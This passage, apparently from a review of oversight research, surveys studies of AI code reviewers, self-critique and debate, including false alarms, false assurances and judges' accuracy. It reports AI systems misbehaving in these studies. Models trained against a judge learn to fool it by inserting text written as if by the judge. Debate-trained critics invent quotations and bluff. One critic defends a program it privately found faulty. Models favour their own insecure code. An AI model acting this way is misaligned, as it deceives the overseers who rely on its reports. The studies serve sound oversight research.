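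The largest ratios are uncertain because they depend on very few errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 missed one bug out of 164 under the longest prompt, and a second miss would have halved its ratio. The bugs may also have been easy to spot. On QuixBugs, a small set of algorithms with known defects, Mistral Small missed 40% of the bugs under the shortest prompt and rejected 40% of the correct programs, so its verdict changes the odds that a program is correct by a factor of only 1.5 in either direction.

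Longer prompts mostly made the models stricter. On MBPP, the largest of the three benchmarks, GPT-4o missed 19 bugs with the shortest prompt and almost none with the longest, but its false alarms rose from 184 to 451. That tradeoff might be worthwhile for software that controls a medical device, but not for a script that someone will run once. However, asking Mistral Small for an explanation made it more lenient on HumanEval.

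An earlier paper, *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (Jin and Chen, 2025), reported an even sharper fall. GPT-4o accepted 52.4% of correct HumanEval programs with the shortest prompt and 11.0% with the longest. Acceptance rose to 85.4% when the prompt made the model describe what the program should do and what it does, then compare the two. However, the experiment included only correct programs, so a prompt that made the model approve everything would have scored 100%.

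### What the false alarms claimed

Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations that AI reviewers gave for rejecting correct code. In almost half (48.2%), the reviewer claimed the program's logic was wrong, often without giving an input on which it would fail. In another 14.1%, the reviewer said the program broke a requirement that the task did not contain. In 13.2%, it claimed an error at a boundary, such as using "less than" instead of "at most", and in 11.7% it misread the task. Complaints about style or speed were rare. An overseer could dismiss many of these false alarms by asking the reviewer for a failing input or for a quote of the requirement that the program violates.

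Correct rejections often came with the wrong diagnosis. When GPT-4o rejected a buggy program under the longest prompt, it described the symptom correctly at least 94% of the time but identified the type of bug only 58% to 71% of the time. In one example, a digit-counting function stopped when the number reached 12 because of a wrong value in the loop. The model correctly said the count would be wrong but blamed missing logic. An overseer can trust such a rejection and still be misled by the model's advice on how to fix the program.

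Jin and Chen reduced false alarms by running both the original program and the model's proposed fix. If both passed the tests and behaved alike, or if only the original passed, they overturned the rejection. If only the fix passed, they kept the rejection. If both failed, the model could try again. False alarms on HumanEval fell from an average of 54.8% to 16.3% across the five models. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, they fell from 46.0% to 8.7%, while missed bugs rose from 1.9% to 3.1%. Its rejections then multiplied the odds that a program had a bug by 11 instead of 2.

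This filter adds a witness to a bare criticism, which is a test that the original program fails and the fixed version passes. The experiment probably overstates the benefit because the filter used the benchmark's own tests. An overseer who had those tests could have run them on the program without asking a reviewer.

### Why models lean in opposite directions

The two sets of results may conflict less than they seem to, because a model that approves an invalid comment on a student's program and a model that rejects a correct program are both accepting a false claim that something is wrong with the code. Models may find such claims plausible. In *Beyond Consensus*, every student program did contain a bug, which could make a mistaken comment harder to recognise.

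The longest prompt used by Jin and Chen may also have encouraged rejection, because it asked for an explanation and a fix only if the model rejected the program. By contrast, the judges in *Beyond Consensus* assessed comments that already included a reason, and they did not have to find one to approve a comment.

Neither explanation covers models that approve wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi report a model that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers on a mathematics benchmark and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. They also cite tests in which a single symbol or a stock opening phrase made Llama-3-70B accept 81% of wrong answers on average, but GPT-4o accepted only 15%. AceMath-7B-RM, a model trained to score mathematics, accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones, almost the same rates as the harsh reviewer in the first section. An overseer therefore has to measure both error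 rates for the particular model, prompt and kind of work.

### False alarms on real code changes

Short exercises leave out most of what makes real code hard to review. *SWR-Bench* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 proposed changes to 12 popular Python projects. Human reviewers had requested substantive revisions to half of them and none to the other half. The researchers also tried to exclude any with a bug that developers later fixed.

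The best combination in their main comparison of tools was the reviewing tool PR-Review, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro. It found 23.2% of the requested changes, and 16.7% of its comments matched a requested change. With GPT-5, the same tool found 35.9% of the requested changes, including 65% of those that affected what the software does, but only 14.7% of its comments matched. Some of the unmatched comments may still have been valid.

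Precision, the share of comments that matched a real request, depended heavily on whether the test included sound work. For PR-Review with Gemini 2.5 Pro, it was about a third on the changes that needed revision, twice as high as on the whole collection. The figures from Zeng and colleagues imply that the tool made about 1.3 comments per change on both the flawed half and the clean half. An overseer would therefore learn almost nothing from seeing that it had commented, and would have to look at what each comment pointed to.

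The tool also missed most of the revisions that changes needed, so its silence about the rest of a change meant little. It found 38% of the needed revisions in changes that needed only one, but just 9% in changes that needed five or more. An overseer who fixes the one problem it reports in a change that needs many revisions could easily assume that the rest is sound.

Zeng and colleagues examined 100 of the tool's false alarms about how the software behaves. In 48, the tool had ignored the surrounding code. For example, it warned that a line would crash if a variable had the wrong type, although another line in the same change guaranteed the right type. In another 17, it called an edit risky only because it was large, and in 13 it did not account for a project's conventions. An overseer who knows the project can refute most complaints of these kinds. Another 16 were vague, such as requests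 to "verify" new logic, and these are harder to refute because they do not claim that anything specific is wrong.

Repeating the review uncovered more problems. Only 27 correctly identified problems appeared in all five runs of the same model, so much of what a single review finds depends on chance. When Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote ten reviews and combined them into one, the share of requested changes it found rose from 13.9% to 30.4%, while its precision stayed at about 17%. The absence of a comment is therefore better evidence of soundness after ten reviews than after one, but the overseer still has to sort through about five false alarms for every useful comment.

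### Models reviewing their own work

Saunders and colleagues showed in 2022 that models can find flaws in their own summaries. Researchers then asked whether a model could use its self-critique to improve its answers. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) summarises the best-known negative result, from Huang and colleagues, who found that self-correction without outside feedback did not reliably improve a model's reasoning and could make it worse. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), a survey, concludes that self-correction works when reliable outside feedback is available. A failing test is an example of such feedback, and it also provides evidence of a flaw that others can check.

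Later experiments suggest that models often miss errors in their own work that they have the knowledge to find. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) placed identical errors either in a model's own output or in text from someone else. On average, the models failed to correct about 64% of the errors in their own output that they could correct in someone else's text. They corrected more of these errors when forced to continue with a word such as "However". The average comes from 14 open models without training in extended reasoning, so it may not apply to newer models that often stop to check their work.

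*Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) tested ten models and found that they judged a code change to be more correct and less risky when it was presented as their own. They also approved insecure changes more often, especially when the change appeared as their previous turn in the conversation. A model's endorsement of its own work therefore deserves less weight than its endorsement of someone else's. Its criticism of its own work may deserve more weight than its criticism of someone else's, because the model made it despite this bias.

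How much less weight an AI's endorsement deserves varies greatly between models. *Articulate but Wrong* (2026) asked models to modernise old code and found 262 cases in which the new version behaved differently from the original. When the models reviewed these cases, they declared 31.7% of their own errors harmless. Five models missed almost none of their errors, while five others missed between 20% and 100%. A model's skill at the task did not predict how well it recognised its own errors. One model that changed the code's behaviour 65% of the time noticed every case, while another that did so 42% of the time noticed none.

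In *Broken by Default* (2026), models reviewed 89 of their own programs that a formal tool had proved vulnerable, and they recognised 70 as vulnerable. However, the prompt asked them to look for vulnerabilities, and the test included no secure programs, so it couldn't measure false alarms.

### Whether a different model helps

If models are lenient with their own work, an overseer could hide who wrote it or use another model. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) recommends the first remedy, having the same model review the work in a new conversation. Song, who wrote that paper, later reanalysed the data in *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) and found little benefit. A new conversation raised the reviewer's combined score for precision and recall from 27.1% to 28.6%, which could easily be chance.

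Song had reviewers look for 150 errors planted in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts written by a Claude model. Two fresh reviews by the same Claude model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by another company's top model found 56.7%. But this was not significantly better than two reviews by the other company's model, so the gain may have come from that model's ability rather than from mixing models. A cheaper model from another company did no better than Claude reviewing its own work. Song also could not verify all the records of the Claude reviews.

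Ability and independence are hard to separate in other experiments too. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) had 37 models check answers to problems. Checking helped less when the answers came from the checker itself or a model in the same family, because the checkers accepted more of the wrong answers.

In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex GPT-5.5 each write solutions to 116 programming problems and then review both sets of solutions. The reviewer could not run the code and had to return either the original program or a revised one.

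| Author | Reviewer | Correct before review | Correct after review | Failing programs fixed | Working programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Claude | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 |
| Codex | Codex | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 |
| Claude | Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 |
| Claude | Codex | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 |

Codex's reviews improved its own programs but made Claude's worse overall. Codex fixed 30% of Claude's failing programs and broke 12% of the working ones, either by acting on a false alarm or possibly by carrying out a real improvement badly. At those rates, its reviews would help only if more than about 29% of the programs were already failing, but fewer than 9% of Claude's were. The rates are rough because so few programs were failing, but the example shows how a reviewer that improves weak work can harm work that is mostly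 sound.

An overseer can also use a second model without asking it for a verdict. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, measured how surprising one model finds another's answer. Models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and a second model can calculate the probability p that it would have given to each token. The measure is

surprise = exp(−average of log p)

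If one model generates the claim that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, and the second model gives "1942" a probability of 2%, the surprise is 50. If the second model gives "1942" a probability of 80%, the surprise is only 1.25.

Gorbett and Jana scored this measure by the chance that a wrong answer ranks as more suspect than a right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On a broad multiple-choice exam, surprise scored 0.73 on average, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. Asking the second model whether the answer was right scored only about 0.52. Having it answer the question itself and comparing the two answers scored 0.76, and 0.90 on school mathematics problems. These models had at most 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may be better at giving verdicts. With models like these, an overseer would do better to have the reviewer attempt the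 task than to ask it whether the answer is right.

One model's surprise at another's answer doesn't reveal a mistake that both models make. For one pair of models with nearly equal accuracy on trivia questions, surprise scored 0.42, slightly worse than guessing. A lack of surprise is therefore a weak endorsement. High surprise is a criticism, but it comes with no evidence that an overseer can check.

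### Critics that are worse than none

A critic can do harm even when the overseer always keeps the best work so far. Du, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Critic Can Hurt*, studied automated searches for the best way to build a predictive model from a table of data. In each round, a language model commented on the results so far and chose which of 96 designs to try next. After eight rounds, the search returned the best design it had found. For comparison, Du and colleagues ran the same search with designs chosen at random.

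With Llama 3.1 8B as the critic, the search did worse than random choice on seven of eight datasets. Scores ranged from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect ranking, and the typical loss was about 0.03. In the worst case, the final score fell from 0.93 to 0.68. The possible gain was much smaller, because random search already came within 0.008 of the best available design. In one run, the critic found a strong design in the first round and praised it in every later round, while choosing steadily worse alternatives.

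The critic could do this because the search tested every design but nobody tested the critic's advice. Du and colleagues deliberately replaced good choices with bad ones to see which errors mattered. Random errors did almost no harm, since the search would have chosen at random without a critic. Errors that consistently steered the search away from good designs used up its limited rounds.

They summarise this in a simple model. In each round, the critic gives good advice with probability q, which is as useful as picking the best of m random designs. With probability β, it gives misleading advice that wastes the round. Otherwise its choice is random. The critic can help only if

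q(m − 1) > β

With q at 0.3 and m at 3, the critic cannot help if it misleads in 60% of rounds or more. A lower rate does not guarantee a benefit. If half of all designs are equally good and the rest are bad, a critic with the same q and m that misleads in 30% of rounds picks a good design 46% of the time, compared with 50% for random choice.

Stronger critics did less damage, though not consistently. Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed within 0.006 of random search on six datasets, but Llama 3.3 70B did worse than random search on five of them. The harm also nearly disappeared in a larger search with 250 designs and 20 rounds. The same model criticised the results and chose the next design, so the experiment cannot show which step caused the harm.

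A simple check removed most of the harm. When a design the critic had chosen failed to improve on the best so far, the search ignored the critic for the next round and chose at random. Across six datasets, this raised the average result from 0.005 below random search to about level with it.

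## Debate experiments with a critic and a judge

A critic's error rates show how much an overseer could learn from it, but the overseer must still make good use of what the critic writes. Researchers test this by comparing two setups on questions with known answers. In consultancy, one AI argues for an answer before a judge, who can sometimes ask it questions. In debate, a second AI may argue against the first. If judges are right more often after debates, the opposing argument has probably helped them.

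### Consultants who have to defend wrong answers

In the usual form of consultancy, which Michael and colleagues introduced in 2023, the experimenter assigns the consultant an answer to defend, which is wrong half the time. Suppose a persuasive consultant gets the judge to accept 95% of the right answers it defends and 85% of the wrong ones. The judge is then correct only 55% of the time. If the consultant instead chose its own answers and was right 75% of the time, the same judge would be correct 75% of the time without being any better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In both cases, the judge's acceptance multiplies the odds that the answer is right by only about 1.1.

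Consultancy looks worse when consultants have to defend wrong answers, which makes debate look better by comparison. Zhang and colleagues note that in the experiments with human consultants, many of the judges' errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. Recchia and colleagues cite a finding by Khan and colleagues (2024) that judges agreed more with stronger consultants and were less accurate as a result. Assigning answers is a reasonable way to test an AI that is trying to mislead, but it is less informative about one that answers as well as it can. For that case, researchers use open consultancy, in which the AI defends its own answer.

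*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) handles the problem by running each set-up twice, once with the AI arguing for the right answer and once for a wrong one. It then measures how much better the AI scores when it argues for the right answer. If the score is the share of judges persuaded, that difference is 10 points for the consultant above, no matter how often the experimenter assigns it a wrong answer.

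### Judges who cannot see the source

Most early experiments used questions about long texts. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results. In 2022, short debates did not make judges more accurate. Michael and colleagues then found that debate worked better than consultancy when the debaters could read the text and the judge could not. Khan and colleagues found the same advantage with AI debaters and weaker judges. Making the debaters more persuasive also made the judges more accurate, whereas persuasiveness harmed judges in consultancy.

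A debater who quotes a passage the judge has never seen gives the judge new information, so the judge can do better without getting better at evaluating arguments. The advantage of debate shrank when judges could read the passage themselves. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested weak AI judges on mathematics, code, logic and images, and found that when nothing was hidden from the judges, debate did not consistently beat letting them answer directly. An overseer reviewing AI-written code usually has all the code too, but not enough time or skill to check it.

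### A critic that may agree

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate with judges who could see everything. A strong model, the proposer, solved a problem. A second copy of the model, the critic, then declared the answer right or wrong and had to keep to that position. After two rounds of speeches from both, a weaker model judged the answer. The comparison was an open consultancy with the same proposer and no critic.

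The problems were 976 programming-contest tasks and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which a model has to infer a rule from example grids and apply it to a new one. Working alone, the debaters solved 61% to 74% of the problems. The judges solved 52% to 65% of the programming tasks, but only 13% and 29% of the puzzles.

Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1. F1 combines precision and recall:

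F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for identifying right answers and the F1 for identifying wrong ones. If 75% of answers were right, a judge that accepted every answer would be correct 75% of the time but have a macro-F1 of only 43 out of 100. The table shows how each judge's results changed from consultancy to debate, with errors given as shares of all the judge's verdicts.

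| Task | Debaters | Judge | Change in score | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 16.0% → 8.7% | 3.5% → 3.4% |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 18.3% → 8.3% | 0.8% → 0% |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 27.7% → 18.5% | 2.5% → 0.8% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 13.5% → 13.5% | 4.6% → 3.4% |
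| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 13.3% → 14.9% | 10.3% → 7.5% |

Debate clearly helped three judges, mostly by getting them to accept fewer wrong answers. About 26% of the answers in the first row were wrong, so that judge's acceptance rate for wrong answers fell from roughly 61% to 33%. The size of its gain depends on the instructions. With a simpler prompt, the judge did better in consultancy, and the advantage of debate fell to 7.3 points. The changes for the last two judges could be due to chance, and the experiment could have missed real gains of less than about three to five points.

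The critics' endorsements also helped, which is easier to see in comparison with a judge who reads only the answer. Claude Opus 4.5 rejected right answers in 21.0% of its verdicts under that condition, probably because it could not solve most of the puzzles itself. Reading the critic's opening statement reduced this to 0.8%, while wrong acceptances rose slightly, from 16.0% to 19.2%. In consultancy, the proposer's defence had already persuaded the judge to accept most of the right answers, along with many more of the wrong ones. Most of the mistakes left for the critic to correct were therefore acceptances of wrong answers.

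### Critics that agreed too easily

Elasky and colleagues call it a "false positive" when a critic approves a wrong answer (a false assurance) and a "false negative" when it objects to a right one (a false alarm). Readers can use their counts to work out how much a judge could learn from each critic's position.

| Critic | Wrong answers criticised | Right answers criticised | A criticism multiplies the odds of an error by | An endorsement divides the odds by |
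|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, puzzles | 78% | 1.3% | 58 | 4.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, puzzles | 49% | 2.8% | 18 | 1.9 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, code | 73% | 4.7% | 15 | 3.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B, code | 47% | 4.4% | 11 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, code | 63% | 16% | 3.8 | 2.2 |

For all five critics, criticisms were stronger evidence than endorsements, though Gemini's figure of 58 is very uncertain because Gemini criticised only one right answer. Jin and Chen found the reverse with AI code reviewers, whose approvals were the stronger evidence. The critics' instructions may explain part of the difference. On the programming tasks, Elasky and colleagues told the critic to agree with any reasonable solution and warned that it would lose if it objected to an answer the judge found correct.

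They also had Claude Opus read transcripts and label the reasoning behind each error, though no person checked a sample of its labels. In 85% to 100% of the false assurances, the critic had accepted the proposer's framing of the problem. On a puzzle, for instance, the critic might check that the new grid followed the proposer's rule without checking that the rule fitted the examples.

False alarms made up 0.8% and 1.7% of all the critics' decisions on the puzzles, but 3.0% to 10.7% on code. In 65% to 85% of the labelled false alarms on code, the critic made a mistake while tracing the program step by step. In one case, it missed that the program reduced a counter at the end of each step, so it predicted an output of −1 when the program printed the correct answer, 3. The proposer pointed out the mistake, but the critic repeated the same trace.

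Elasky and colleagues suggest that such errors are more convincing on code. Anyone can check an invented rule against several worked examples, but a judge who can't run the program will have trouble telling a faulty trace from a correct one.

### When a judge can use the criticism

Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions for debate to help. The critic must be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge is after reading only the answer, and the judge must check the critic's claims.

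The critics met the first condition in the three successful pairings. In the gpt-oss pairing, the critic was slightly worse than the judge, and in the smaller Qwen pairing it was only 0.7 points better. In all five pairings, the debating models solved 60% to 74% of the problems but scored 76% to 91% when judging answers, so being better at checking than at solving was not enough for a pairing to succeed.

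For the second condition, Claude Opus labelled whether judges had checked anything themselves before reaching a correct verdict, such as by tracing the program or working out the puzzle's rule. The three judges that benefited from debate checked in 78% to 100% of cases, with or without a critic. The gpt-oss judge's rate fell from 67–82% without a critic to 16–31% with one, and Qwen3-4B's fell from 61–67% to 25–53%. These two judges tended to repeat or defer to what the debaters had said.

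Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment cannot show whether a careful judge would benefit from a critic no better than itself, or whether a careless judge would benefit from an excellent critic. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation is a hypothesis, since they tested only five pairings.

A further test, which replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the 122B model already acting as proposer and critic, supports the first condition. The larger judge scored 80.5 in consultancy, compared with 69.2 for the smaller one, but their debate scores were almost identical, at 83.7 and 83.3. Debate's advantage over consultancy therefore shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3 when the judge was as capable as the critic. With the simpler prompt, the advantage was only 1.9 points, which could be due to chance.

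Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. When the judges in the successful pairings saw only the answer and that statement, 94% to 99% of their verdicts were the same as after the full debate. For the larger Qwen pairing, this shorter version cost about $21 for the whole set of programming tasks, compared with $58 for full debates. Giving the judge a second consultant, with its own answer and defence, made no clear difference for the larger Qwen pairing and lowered the smaller one's score by 5.6 points.

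### Two debates about faulty programs

In one of the published transcripts, the proposer had to write a program that builds a tree of n points whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. A point's subtree contains the point itself and everything below it. With three points, the total is 5 if two points hang directly from the top one, and 6 if all three form a line. The smallest possible total is 2n − 1, but the proposer's program checked only that the total was at least n, so it accepted a request for a three-point tree with a total of 3, which is impossible.

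The critic declared the program correct and listed five inputs it had traced. One asked for two points with a total of 2, which the critic marked as a success, although two points always have a total of 3. While preparing its first speech, the critic worked out the true minimum and noticed that the program might be wrong. It then reasoned that its instructions required it to defend its original position, and wrote a speech calling the program fundamentally correct.

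The judge tried three points and a total of 3. It traced the program, found that the resulting tree had a total of 5, and marked both the program and the critic's approval as wrong. The critic's private reasoning appears in the record alongside its speech, so the judge may have learned the true minimum from it, but the judge came up with the failing input itself. In their summary of the debate, Elasky and colleagues say the critic argued that the program's check was too weak, but in the full transcript its speeches defend the program. The critic could choose whether to agree or disagree, but after choosing, it was in the same position as a consultant assigned a wrong answer.

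A debate between the gpt-oss models went wrong in another way. The problem gives a radius n, and the proposer's program printed four times the smallest power of two that is at least n. That matches the three sample answers but fails when n is 4, printing 16 instead of 20. The critic rightly called the program wrong but misread it as printing 4n, and claimed it would print 12 when n is 3. It prints 16, which is correct. The judge noticed the misreading and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

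Both of the critic's counterexamples were false in the case that Elasky and colleagues present as a judge ignoring a valid one. The judge should have given the critic's objection little weight and then tested the program on other inputs, because refuting a criticism's evidence does not show that the work is sound.

### Work without a reliable answer key

Elasky and colleagues chose contest problems and puzzles, which have answers a computer can check, partly because an earlier experiment had gone wrong. On BigCodeBench, a collection of everyday programming tasks, debate had appeared to raise the rate at which judges accepted faulty programs from 30% to 90%. They traced the increase to errors in the benchmark, and an AI-assisted review found problems in 646 of its 1,140 tasks.

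One task asked for a series covering a range of dates, including the first and last. The range from 1 to 10 January has ten days, but the test required nine. Both debaters wrote programs that returned ten, and the judge accepted them, so the benchmark wrongly recorded errors. Research plans and essays have no answer key, and Elasky and colleagues leave open whether debate would help with them.

### Human judges

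Carro and colleagues tested people on scientific and technological subjects that few of them knew well, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words.

Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after a consultancy. Judging by the percentages, the groups had only 92 and 80 people. The rise after debate was statistically significant, but the debate group started about ten points behind and finished about nine ahead, and that final difference could easily be due to chance in groups this small. The experimenters also assigned the positions to be argued, so the consultant defended a falsehood half the time and one debater always did. The experiment shows that people can learn from two opposed arguments,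 but it does not test how they treat a critic that is free to agree.

Confident people were right more often. Across this group and others who read debates, 61.3% of answers were right, compared with 75% among people who reported at least 85% confidence. Only about 28% of people were that confident, so an overseer relying on them would need another way to decide most cases.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19, a subject many already had strong views on. They were right 70.1% of the time after debates. AI judges given the same people's demographic profiles and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time.

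AI judges did not benefit from debate as consistently in tests by Carro and colleagues. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%, no better than guessing. Debate could also strengthen false beliefs. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false general view of a subject, its accuracy on related questions fell from 13.1% to 8.1% after debates. With a true view, its accuracy rose slightly, from 91.4% to 93.4%. AI judges may therefore be a poor guide to how debate will affect human overseers.

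### Debaters trained to win

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) write in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that debate helped judges in the 2023 experiments when skilled people argued, but not when GPT-4 did. Training could produce better debaters, but it could also teach them to exploit the judge.

Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, trained a Gemini model on difficult mathematics problems, with a weaker model as judge. In one version, the judge read each solution and rewarded the model if it believed the final answer. In the debate version, the same model also learned to act as a critic. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and the rewards were

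author's reward = share of votes for the solution

critic's reward = 1 − author's reward

Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, and by 60% of the way through training, almost every solution contained text written as if by the judge or the critic. With a critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers. The gain is modest, but accuracy also stayed near its peak. This stability matters more than the higher peak when nobody knows the true answers, because developers could not tell when to stop training.

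The critic became less honest during training. At first it often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end it rarely did, even when it was instructed to confirm correct work. It learned to point out steps that the author really had skipped, and to quibble over wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. This happened because a critic gets almost no reward for helping the judge accept a correct solution.

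The critic behaved much worse when Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words. It invented quotations from the solution, falsely accused the author of misreading the question, and put its claims in bold or capital letters. With this weaker judge, letting the author reply made the judge more reliable and the trained model more accurate. Elasky and colleagues found almost no benefit from replies, but their critics had not learned to bluff, so replies had less to correct.

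Even with the stronger judge, the critic won almost every debate in early trials by writing at length. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting critiques to between 50 and 150 words, but a short limit can also prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error. They believe that without such restrictions, debate training will usually teach critics to manipulate the judge. They also cite concurrent work by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which training made answers more accurate but also taught critics to win with spurious objections.

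In a final experiment, Kenton and colleagues rewarded the critic for being right, as checked against the known answers, and it learned to classify solutions accurately as right or wrong. When they instead rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge was hard to sway or its votes were too erratic to learn from.

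## Experiments that plant false criticisms and false assurances

In debate experiments, the critics choose which answers to attack and which to approve. Their false alarms and false assurances concern different answers, so one kind may fool the judge more often because the answers it concerns are harder to judge. Researchers can make a fairer comparison by writing the false alarms and false assurances themselves and showing a model the same work with and without them.

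### False notes in a security audit

Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, asked language models to look for security flaws in C and C++ functions, which are self-contained pieces of a program. The functions came in pairs, a vulnerable version and the version developers had fixed. With most functions, the model also received notes from a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it. The notes listed risky operations, such as reading from an array, along with the checks that protected each one and any that were missing.

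To create a false assurance, Liu and Gao edited the notes on a vulnerable function, replacing a true statement that a check was missing with a claim that it existed. To create a false alarm, they claimed that a fixed function lacked a check or that its check didn't protect the operation. A model could refute either kind of false note by reading the function. Liu and Gao compared the false notes with true notes about the same operations, because any note draws the model's attention to that part of the code.

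The whole study covered 916 pairs of functions, eleven model configurations from four companies, and 16,572 audits. The table gives the results for the first four configurations, including how often each model's answer disputed the false note.

| Model | Vulnerable functions caught, true notes → false assurances | Fixed functions cleared, true notes → false alarms | False assurances disputed | False alarms disputed |
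|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepseek-chat | 75% → 64% | 67% → 79% | 28% | 80% |
| deepseek-flash, with reasoning | 87% → 90% | 37% → 55% | 14% | 49% |
| deepseek-v4-pro, with reasoning | 97% → 83% | 29% → 32% | 7% | 26% |
| qwen-plus | 88% → 87% | 31% → 39% | 45% | 36% |

With false assurances, deepseek-chat missed ten vulnerable functions that it had caught with true notes, and caught only one that it had missed with true notes. The drop for deepseek-v4-pro could be due to chance, because it is based on only 29 functions. False assurances significantly lowered detection in four of seven other models, by 13 to 19 percentage points.

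False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the eleven configurations, and they significantly raised it in two. True notes hardly helped, since showing a model everything the analyser had found raised its accuracy by only about two points, which could be chance. Adding such notes to an audit therefore has little benefit, and a wrong assurance can make the audit much less accurate.

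Accuracy is a poor measure of how much a model defers to the notes. A model that already flags nearly every function can't flag many more because of a false alarm. So Liu and Gao also measured how far each kind of false note moved verdicts towards its own claim, compared with true notes:

asymmetry = rise in "safe" verdicts under false assurances − rise in "vulnerable" verdicts under false alarms

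The measure is zero if a model follows false assurances and false alarms equally. Liu and Gao devised it after seeing the first four configurations, so they wrote a prediction and an analysis plan before running the other seven. The average asymmetry in the new models was +0.16, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.10 to 0.24. False assurances increased "safe" verdicts by about 11 per hundred functions, while false alarms reduced "vulnerable" verdicts by about six. Six of the seven models showed the asymmetry. The exception, kimi-k2.6, called most functions vulnerable whatever the notes claimed. Liu and Gao published the prediction only after collecting the data, so outsiders cannot verify when they wrote it.

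### Why the false assurances worked

When deepseek-chat received a false alarm, it usually went to the operation, found the check and rejected the note. When it received a false assurance, it more often repeated the claim as a fact and moved on. Liu and Gao suggest that the model starts searching when told something is missing and stops when told it is present. An early trial on 30 pairs fits this explanation. When they presented true notes as a checklist, the model judged more functions safe after working through it, and the number of pairs it got right fell from ten to five or six.

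False assurances might also be harder to refute, because the model has to establish that a check is absent. To test this, Liu and Gao gave deepseek-chat the notes in a separate step and asked it only to confirm or refute each claim. It refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms, so it could recognise most false assurances but often didn't check them during an audit. Difficulty may still explain part of the gap, since among 57 pairs of functions, the model refuted every false assurance about a function in 36 cases and every false alarm in 48.

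Checking also revealed more about assurances than about alarms. The model wrongly refuted 2% of the true assurances, but 45% of the true alarms (statements that something was missing). A refutation therefore multiplies the odds that an assurance is false by about 38, and the odds that an alarm is false by only 1.8. The figure of 38 is rough because it depends on about four wrong refutations, but the difference is very large.

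These figures also make the models' resistance to false alarms less impressive. Deepseek-chat seems to have resisted them partly because it tends to dismiss alarms. Every false alarm in the audits concerned a fixed function, so dismissing alarms raised accuracy on those cases. An overseer who used the same model to sort real warnings from false ones might miss many of the real ones.

The exception among the first four models was qwen-plus, which disputed false assurances more often than false alarms. It gave the correct verdict in 35 of the 37 cases where it disputed an assurance. But on a later sample of functions, false assurances did lower its detection rate, from 89% to 78%.

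### Remedies for false assurances

Liu and Gao first tried changing how the audit presented the notes. The best of four versions labelled each assurance as something for the model to verify, and it raised deepseek-chat's detection under false assurances from 64% to 82%. However, they had chosen that version using the same functions on which they measured this gain. On new functions, detection rose only from 38% to 45%, which could be chance.

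Another version printed the line of code that each note cited, but this did not help the model, even though the line contradicted the false assurance. Removing all assurances did not help either, and it lowered detection by ten points when the notes were true.

Checking the notes in a separate step worked better. One call to the model compared each claim with the code, and a second audited the function using the remaining notes and a list of the claims that the code contradicted. Liu and Gao finalized this method and then tested it once on 300 new pairs. The detection rate under false assurances rose from 54% to 66% for deepseek-chat, with no loss when the notes were true. For qwen-plus, it rose from 78% to 84%, which could be chance. In an earlier trial, telling the auditor which claims were false helped about twice as much as silently deleting them.

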